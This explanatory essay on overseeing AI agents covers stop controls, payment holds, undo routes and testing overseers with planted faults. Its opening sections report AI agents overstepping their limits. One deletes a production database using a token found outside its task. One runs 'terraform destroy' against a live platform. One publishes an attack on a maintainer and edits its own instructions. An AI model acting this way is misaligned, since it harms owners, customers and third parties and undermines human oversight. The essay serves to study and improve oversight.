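Withdrawing an agent's credentials works only if the owner knows which ones it has. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database in April 2026 used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Nobody there knew that it could also delete data. A list of the permissions the company had meant to give the agent would not have included this access.

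The agent was working on a routine task in the test environment, so Crane had no particular reason to watch it, and the deletion took nine seconds, which left no time to intervene. Crane alerted the hosting company, Railway, within ten minutes, but by then all that was left was to try to recover the data.

Alexey Grigorev had more opportunity to intervene. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, describes an evening in February 2026 that he spent moving a website to Amazon's cloud service with Claude Code. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a written plan and records what already exists in a "state file". Grigorev had left this file on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create everything again.

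Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and asked why it was creating so many, which was good oversight. Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates and, while it did so, fetched the old computer's files and pointed the agent to them. The agent unpacked them and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which described a live platform holding two and a half years of students' coursework.

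The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy" because that would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev read this, thought it was logical and let the agent continue. The command deleted the coursework database and the rest of the live platform.

Grigorev was watching, had a stop control that had already worked that night, and saw the command before it ran, but did not know that the command now referred to different systems. At that point, Grigorev needed to find out exactly what the command would delete, and to get that answer from Terraform rather than the agent. Grigorev now reviews every plan by hand and runs destructive commands personally.

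The same could happen to a manager who lets the agent "reverse this morning's batch" without checking which batch it has selected. An owner who has just interrupted an agent is under pressure to fix the problem quickly, and should be especially careful about letting the same agent make the repairs.

### An agent its operator hardly watched

Some owners barely check what their agents are doing. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a 1,100-word blog post attacking his character.

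Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces a statement from the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously. The operator had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. Their replies to the agent were five to ten words long. When it told them about comments on its code, they usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the attack or reading it before it was published.

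The operator could have seen much of what the agent was doing, because its posts and comments were public. Shambaugh used those records to show that the agent was active for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. It stayed active for about 51 more hours, so it had plenty of time to do more before anyone stopped it.

The operator knew less about the agent's instructions, which included "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The agent could edit the file containing them, and the operator could not say when some of the lines had appeared.

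The operator could also have stopped the agent, which ran on a virtual machine they controlled. When it reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator has not explained why. The virtual machine kept the operator's personal data safe but did not protect the people the agent wrote about.

This account relies heavily on an anonymous person with an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. If the operator directed it, the case is ordinary harassment with a new tool; otherwise, the operator had turned off approval without replacing it.

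A stop control does not help if the owner waits to see what happens next. The finance manager could avoid this by writing down what will trigger a stop before there is pressure to keep the agent running. Triggers might include a supplier's complaint that a payment went to the wrong account, or a report that does not match the payment system. The manager then only has to recognise the event, because the written authority agreed at the start already allows them to stop the agent.

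### Interrupting instead of approving

Yue and Grigorev both let an agent work and stepped in when something looked wrong. Many experienced users of coding agents do the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

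Anthropic describes this as a change of strategy. New users tend to approve each action before it happens, so they presumably have less to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent start and redirect it when necessary.

Watching the agent work instead of approving every action may improve oversight. Approval prompts achieve little if people stop reading them, as many of Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done. Someone who watches the work without prompts may notice more than someone who clicks "allow" all day.

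The figures do not show that experienced users notice more of what matters, though. People interrupt for many reasons, including a change of mind, and nobody counted how many harmful actions went uninterrupted. The people who keep using Claude Code may also have differed from other users at the start. Interruptions per turn can also rise while interruptions per action fall. If new users' turns contained 10 actions each and experienced users' turns contained 20, new users would interrupt 5 times per 1,000 actions and experienced users 4.5 times.

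The data seem to reflect a different kind of oversight, which suits some work better than others. A programmer who interrupts an agent halfway through an edit can usually restore the earlier version of the file. They can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its mistakes away from other systems. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone must configure each new capability. The finance manager can't run real payments in a sandbox, and interrupting the agent halfway through a batch doesn't reverse the payments already made, though it stops the rest.

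### Making time with a payment delay

Better equipment can shorten part of the response. The finance manager decides to stop the agent at 2:06, but the last payment goes out at 2:12, and the agent makes 30 payments in those six minutes. If the manager had a single control that stopped all payments within half a minute of the decision, the agent would make only two or three.

But that half-minute would begin only once the manager had decided to stop the agent, so the 30 payments made while the manager was noticing and deciding would still go out. A command that has already reached a bank or database may also still run. The deletion at PocketOS would have finished before such a control took effect.

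A payment delay does more than a faster halt. Suppose the payment system holds each of the agent's payments for 30 minutes before sending it to the bank. At 2:12 all 60 are still waiting, and the manager can cancel them. So are the 90 that the agent made in the 18 minutes before the alert. The number of payments made after the alert that have already gone when the manager stops the agent is:

payments gone = payments per minute × (response time − delay)

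If the delay is longer than the response, the answer is zero. With a ten-minute delay, it is 5 × (12 − 10) = 10.

The delay must be as long as the company's slowest likely response. If the alert arrives at 2 a.m. and the manager reads it at 8 a.m., the agent can make 1,800 payments in that time, and a 30-minute hold would catch only the last 150. The company could hold payments until the next working afternoon, or let the agent run only when the manager or a deputy is at work. Suppliers who expect payment within 30 days will hardly notice a one-day delay.

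A hold is useful only if somebody can cancel the held actions and the agent can't release them early. It doesn't help with faults discovered after it ends, such as an overpayment that the manager finds in the monthly review.

### Whether an action can really be undone

The company should test whether it can undo actions taken through the route the agent uses. At the time of PocketOS's loss, a customer who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent sent its request to Railway's API, the interface for other software, where deletion was immediate and final. Abdelwahab confirms the difference in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and says Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

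Railway's documentation had described the difference, but customers could easily miss it. After another customer lost a database on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did, an employee explained in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the recovery period covered only deletions made through the dashboard. An owner who had tested the undo button there would have wrongly concluded that the agent's deletions could be undone too. For the same reason, the finance manager should have the agent make a small test payment and then cancel it, instead of cancelling one entered by hand.

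Backups need the same scrutiny. PocketOS's recent backups disappeared with the data, and Crane at first had to restore a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the rest from its own systems. Grigorev's automatic backups also vanished with the database, but Amazon's engineers found a copy that customers couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Both owners recovered their data because a supplier happened to have data they didn't know about. Grigorev now keeps separate backups, and every night an automated job restores one and runs a query to check that it works.

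Restoring the data doesn't undo what happened while it was missing. PocketOS's customers are mostly car rental firms, and on the Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. MJ Rathbun published an apology, but the attack on Shambaugh stayed online.

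The invoice agent's actions also vary in how easily they can be undone. The manager can cancel a held payment completely. A regular supplier will probably return an overpayment as a deduction from the next bill, after some phone calls. Money in a fraudster's account may be gone within hours, so the clerk who checks the 60 payments should start with those to new accounts.

### Keeping the evidence and telling people

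Before anyone repairs the agent, IT should copy its activity record, instructions and memory, because repairs can destroy evidence. After Yue stopped her agent, it edited its own memory file to add her request as a permanent rule. The edit may have been useful, but it also changed the file an investigator would want to see. In the MJ Rathbun case, a dated history of the instructions could have shown whether the operator or the agent wrote "Don't stand down".

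The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for those records. When Crane asked the coding agent why it had deleted the database, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This account may be true, but the request Railway received is much better evidence of what the agent did.

The finance manager should call the bank first, because it may still be able to hold a payment, and then tell the finance director, the vendor and any supplier who is owed an explanation. For a high-risk agent, the company would also have legal duties to suspend use and report. Finding the right person can take longer than stopping the agent. Crane was still waiting after 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. Around midnight, Grigorev had to buy a support contract with a guaranteed response time, which added about 10%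 to the bill. Before launch, the finance manager should find out whom to call at the bank, what hours they answer, and how long after a payment the bank can still recall it.

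## Testing whether the oversight works

Suppose the finance manager has stopped 22 faulty payments in the agent's first four months. That could be most of the faults or only a few, because a fault the manager misses looks like a sound payment until somebody complains. To find out what share the manager catches, the company has to test the manager on payments it already knows to be sound or faulty.

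A checklist can't show whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives examples of items an auditor might look for, such as a stop button and an overseer who knows about automation bias. A company could have both and still miss most faults. The paper's alternative is to test whether overseers detect errors, which it warns can take a lot of money and expertise. That is true of experiments comparing ways of organising oversight, but testing one manager on one agent can be fairly cheap.

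### Sensitivity and bias

The test has to count false alarms as well as faults caught. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from background noise. Each decision about a payment has one of four outcomes:

| | Faulty payment | Sound payment |
|---|---|---|
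| **Manager stops it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Manager lets it through** | Miss | Correct rejection |

(In a "correct rejection", the manager rightly rejects the idea that something is wrong.)

The theory assumes that every payment arouses some degree of suspicion. Faulty payments arouse more on average, but some look ordinary, and some sound payments look odd. The manager stops a payment when the suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the manager can tell faulty payments from sound ones. Response bias, written c, measures how readily the manager stops a payment of either kind. *XRIndex*, a study of people searching X-ray images for threats, gives the formulas:

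d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 10% becomes −1.28.

Suppose the company gives the manager 20 faulty payments and 40 sound ones. The manager stops 14 of the faulty payments (70%) and 4 of the sound ones (10%). Then d′ = 0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 1.81 (calculated from unrounded values), and c = −0.5 × (0.52 − 1.28) = 0.38.

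A sensitivity of 1.81 means that, on average, faulty payments look 1.81 standard deviations more suspicious to the manager than sound ones. Someone who guessed would score about 0. The positive bias means the manager leans towards letting payments through. With the same sensitivity and no bias, the manager would catch about 82% of faults but wrongly hold 18% of sound payments. On the 120 invoices a month with new bank accounts, the manager would catch about one more fault and keep nine more suppliers waiting. Whether this bias is a mistake depends on how much a fault costs.

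Comparing d′ before and after a change can be misleading. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 professional airport screeners to judge 128 images, sometimes normally and sometimes with instructions to call bags suspicious more readily. The instructions should have changed only their bias, but d′ fell as well. A possible reason is that some threats are much harder to see than others, whereas d′ assumes that suspicion varies equally for bags with and without threats. An adjusted measure, d_a, allows for the difference through a number s:

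d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

After a second experiment with 124 officers, Sterchi and colleagues recommended always calculating d_a with s = 0.5 alongside d′. The adjustment matters for the two imaginary training courses, one good and one frightening. Both raised the number of faults the manager caught from four of eight to six, but the frightening course also raised the number of sound payments held from six of 112 to 40.

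| | d′ | c | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.61 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| After the good course | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.87 |
| After the frightening course | 1.04 | −0.15 | 1.08 |

The frightening course made the manager much worse at telling payments apart according to d′, but mainly more cautious according to d_a. Nobody has measured s for payments, so the company should calculate both d′ and d_a and distrust any conclusion that holds under only one of them.

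Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, which would matter for the recruiter. People can agree on whether a bank account is wrong, but they disagree about what makes a ranking unfair, so the company would have to choose a standard before it could count the recruiter's hits and misses.

### Planting faults

Airports already test their screeners with planted faults. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener gets feedback on whether they found it. Screeners would otherwise get little feedback, because real threats are rare (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Studies have found that screeners detect about 80% to 90% of the planted images. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the data protection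 authority for the EU's own institutions, recommends the technique as a model for people who oversee automated decisions.

An internal auditor could run a similar programme for the invoice agent, planting five faulty cases and ten sound ones a month. At two minutes each, they would take the manager half an hour.

The auditor begins by choosing the faults, which should cover everything the company wants the manager to catch. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 160 students search for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each target appeared in only 10% of the ordinary displays, and people tend to miss rare targets. The researchers then mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, and showed the students afterwards where it was. When every extra display contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter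 but not the other. If every planted fault is a wrong bank account, the manager may get good at spotting wrong accounts but still miss faults in credit notes.

The faults must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from a European airport, and about a third looked wrong. Some weapons seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay in implausible places, such as on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise such images can score well without being good at finding weapons. Before using a planted invoice, the auditor could mix it with nine real ones and ask clerks to pick it out. If they usually can, the forgery needs to be more realistic.

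**The auditor has to keep the faults from causing real harm.** For this reason, AESIA would confine deliberate errors to test environments. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) allows them more widely, provided that they don't affect individuals or worsen the operators' performance. Threat image projection meets the first condition, because the bomb exists only on the screen. For the invoice agent, the payment system could mark each faulty test invoice in a way the manager can't see, and refuse to pay it even if the manager approves it. IT should check that the system blocks these payments before the auditor plants the first fault. The manager may phone the supplier, so the number on file should reach the auditor. For the recruiter, the auditor should invent applicants and never alter a real person's score.

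Where the auditor inserts the fault determines what the test measures. Sending a false invoice to the agent tests the whole arrangement, because the agent or the automated check may stop it before the manager sees it. Altering a proposal after the agent and the automated check have finished tests only the manager. The auditor needs mostly altered proposals to measure the manager's catch rate, but should send a few false invoices as well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a fault counts as caught only if the manager stops it before the payment would have gone out.

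The auditor should vary the timing of the faults so that the manager can't predict when to pay attention, and record when in a session each one appears. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, cites a study of working screeners whose detection of planted images fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. If the manager mostly misses faults after the first 15 minutes, shorter sessions may help more than another course.

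The ten sound cases should look as odd as the faults. One might involve a supplier that really has changed banks and confirms it by phone. Without such cases, the manager could score well by stopping anything unusual. Airport screeners could do the same when airports judge them only by the share of planted threats they find.

Finally, after each decision on a planted case, the screen shows the manager that the case was planted, whether the decision was right and where the evidence was. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets seem to help mainly because people come to expect more targets, not because of feedback alone. The manager still needs the feedback, if only to avoid investigating a supplier that doesn't exist.

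The same finding means that the programme changes what it measures. In one of the experiments, students found 68.0% of rare targets when no others were planted and 75.6% when some were. This improvement is a good reason to keep the programme running, but a company that stops it after four months shouldn't assume that the manager's score will last.

### How much twenty faults can show

After four months, the manager has judged 20 planted faults and caught 14. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. The manager might therefore miss between one and four of the eight real faults a month among invoices with new bank accounts. The false alarm rate is 10% (four in 40) but could be anywhere from 4% to 23%, and d′ could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.6.

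If the manager catches only 11 of the next 20 faults, chance could easily explain the drop. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 60% and 78%, but at five faults a month the test would take 20 months. The vendor will probably have changed the model by then, and the EDPS checklist calls for reassessing the oversight after every update. A company with several reviewers can combine their results to learn sooner whether its oversight works overall, but the combined figure won't show how well each reviewer is doing.

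The company can compare the planted faults with real ones discovered later through suppliers' complaints or the monthly review. If the manager caught 14 of the 20 planted faults but only three of the nine real ones known so far, the planted faults are probably too easy to spot.

### Override rates and response times

Planting faults takes work, so a company may prefer figures that its software already collects. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, because a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It also suggests tracking how long they take to respond, because short times may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

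The override rate depends on the agent as well as the overseer:

override rate = fault rate × catch rate + (1 − fault rate) × false alarm rate

With ten faults in 2,000 proposals, four very different overseers would produce these figures:

| Overseer | Faults caught, of 10 | Sound payments stopped, of 1,990 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Catches 70%, with 10% false alarms | 7 | 199 | 10.3% |
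| Refuses every 200th payment unread | Almost none | About 10 | 0.5% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A perfect overseer has the same override rate as someone who refuses payments at random. When faults are this rare, the rate mostly reflects false alarms, so pushing the manager to override more often would mainly delay more payments to suppliers. A month without overrides proves little if the manager saw only 100 proposals, because there is a 61% chance that none of them was faulty.

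The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system, or they may usually have agreed with it for good reasons. Nobody can tell which without knowing how often the system was wrong and which recommendations the officers rejected.

A low override rate can also come from pressure not to override. Poland's employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers had the authority to change the result. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser working under one of those managers could have noticed every mistake and still changed nothing.

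The override rate is more useful alongside the reasons for reviewers' decisions. ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator, recommends analysing why reviewers accept or reject a system's output as well as how often. A recruiter who rarely changes a ranking should therefore record what they looked at when they agreed with it, as evidence that the decision was not solely automated. A sudden change in the rate also needs an explanation. If the finance manager's overrides fall from 5% to 0.5% while the agent and its work stay the same, the manager may have stopped checking the agent's work.

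Response time is similarly ambiguous. Programmers who caught a silent defect spent longer on the task than those who missed one, but volunteers who saw an approval request organised around its consequences decided faster than those with a full log, and did no worse. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, planted targets made students search longer before deciding that nothing was there (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76), and the students found more of the rare targets. In the third, the students again found more, but took no longer over displays without a target.

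A very short approval time can rule out a proper check. If confirming a bank account by phone takes at least a minute, a manager who approves a request six seconds after opening it, with no earlier call on record, didn't confirm the account. A long approval time doesn't show that the manager checked, because the request may have been open while they did something else.

IMDA also suggests using data analytics to find "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ sharply from other reviewers'. This could help a company choose whose work to examine first. But if nine out of ten recruiters approve everything without reading it, the outlier will be the one who reads the CVs.

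### What to do after a poor result

The company should decide before the test what counts as a poor result. The ICO's *Human review*, written for organisations that audit their own AI systems, says a test plan should include target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances. The right response to a poor result depends on what the manager missed and who else missed it.

| What the tests show | Likely cause | Response |
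|---|---|---|
| The manager misses many kinds of fault that colleagues catch under the same conditions | Skill or habits | Retrain the manager, who approves no payments until they pass a new test |
| Misses cluster late in sessions or on busy days | Too many requests | Narrow the agent's permissions and give some kinds of invoice back to the clerks |
| Everyone misses the same kind of fault | The evidence is missing or hard to see | Add an automated check, and bar the agent from those payments until it works |
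| The manager notices faults but approves the payments anyway | Pressure to pay on time | Remove the pressure |
| Too many faults still get through after these changes, or a large share of proposals need correcting | The agent is not good enough | Withdraw the agent |

Airports already use the first of these responses. Under EU rules, a screener who scores below the minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before returning to work. The last response follows the EDPS checklist, under which a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in production.

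With so few planted faults, the company will often have to act on uncertain results. It can reasonably require less evidence for cautious steps than for risky ones. If the manager catches 14 of 20 when the target is 80%, the shortfall could be chance, but lowering a payment limit for a month does little harm and is easy to reverse. Raising the limit needs stronger evidence. The manager would have to catch 18 of 20 for the 95% interval (70% to 97%) to lie almost entirely above 70%.

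A company can withdraw the agent only if somebody else can do its work. The ICO suggests having a manual or hybrid process to fall back on and agreeing how long it can replace the agent. If processing an invoice by hand takes six minutes, 2,000 invoices a month take 200 hours, which is more than one full-time clerk can work. A company that has moved all its clerks to other jobs may have to keep a failing agent.

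### Surveillance and blame

A planted-fault programme deceives a named manager to record how accurately and quickly they work, and the manager may reasonably object. The company should tell the manager that the programme exists, what it records and who sees the results, and keep only the timing and content of the faults secret. It should also not use individual scores to set pay. A bonus for catching planted faults would give the manager a reason to look for signs that a fault was planted, and colleagues a reason to warn each other.

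Fear of a bad score could also make the manager hold every doubtful payment, or hide mistakes that the company needs to know about. EDPS recommends investigating the root causes of a failure and warns against scapegoating. If an operator misses a critical alert, EDPS would want the organisation to ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. This doesn't excuse a manager who approves payments without reading them despite having enough time and clear evidence, but the company has to establish that the manager had both.

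Giving the same cases to other people helps to show whether missed faults are due to the manager or to the conditions of the review. Suppose the manager misses six planted faults, and three experienced colleagues, working with the same screen and the same two minutes, each miss at least five of them. A replacement would then probably miss the same faults.

This comparison is still limited, because colleagues in a quiet room don't have the manager's targets or deadlines. Those pressures can matter a lot, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed overpayments from welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. According to the EDPS, employees were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices, but management set targets that rewarded the number issued over their accuracy, and many went out without proper review. Some of those employees might have done well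 on a test with planted errors and unlimited time. The auditor should therefore plant faults during the manager's ordinary working day, including the last afternoon of the quarter, when suppliers are calling and the monthly accounts are due.
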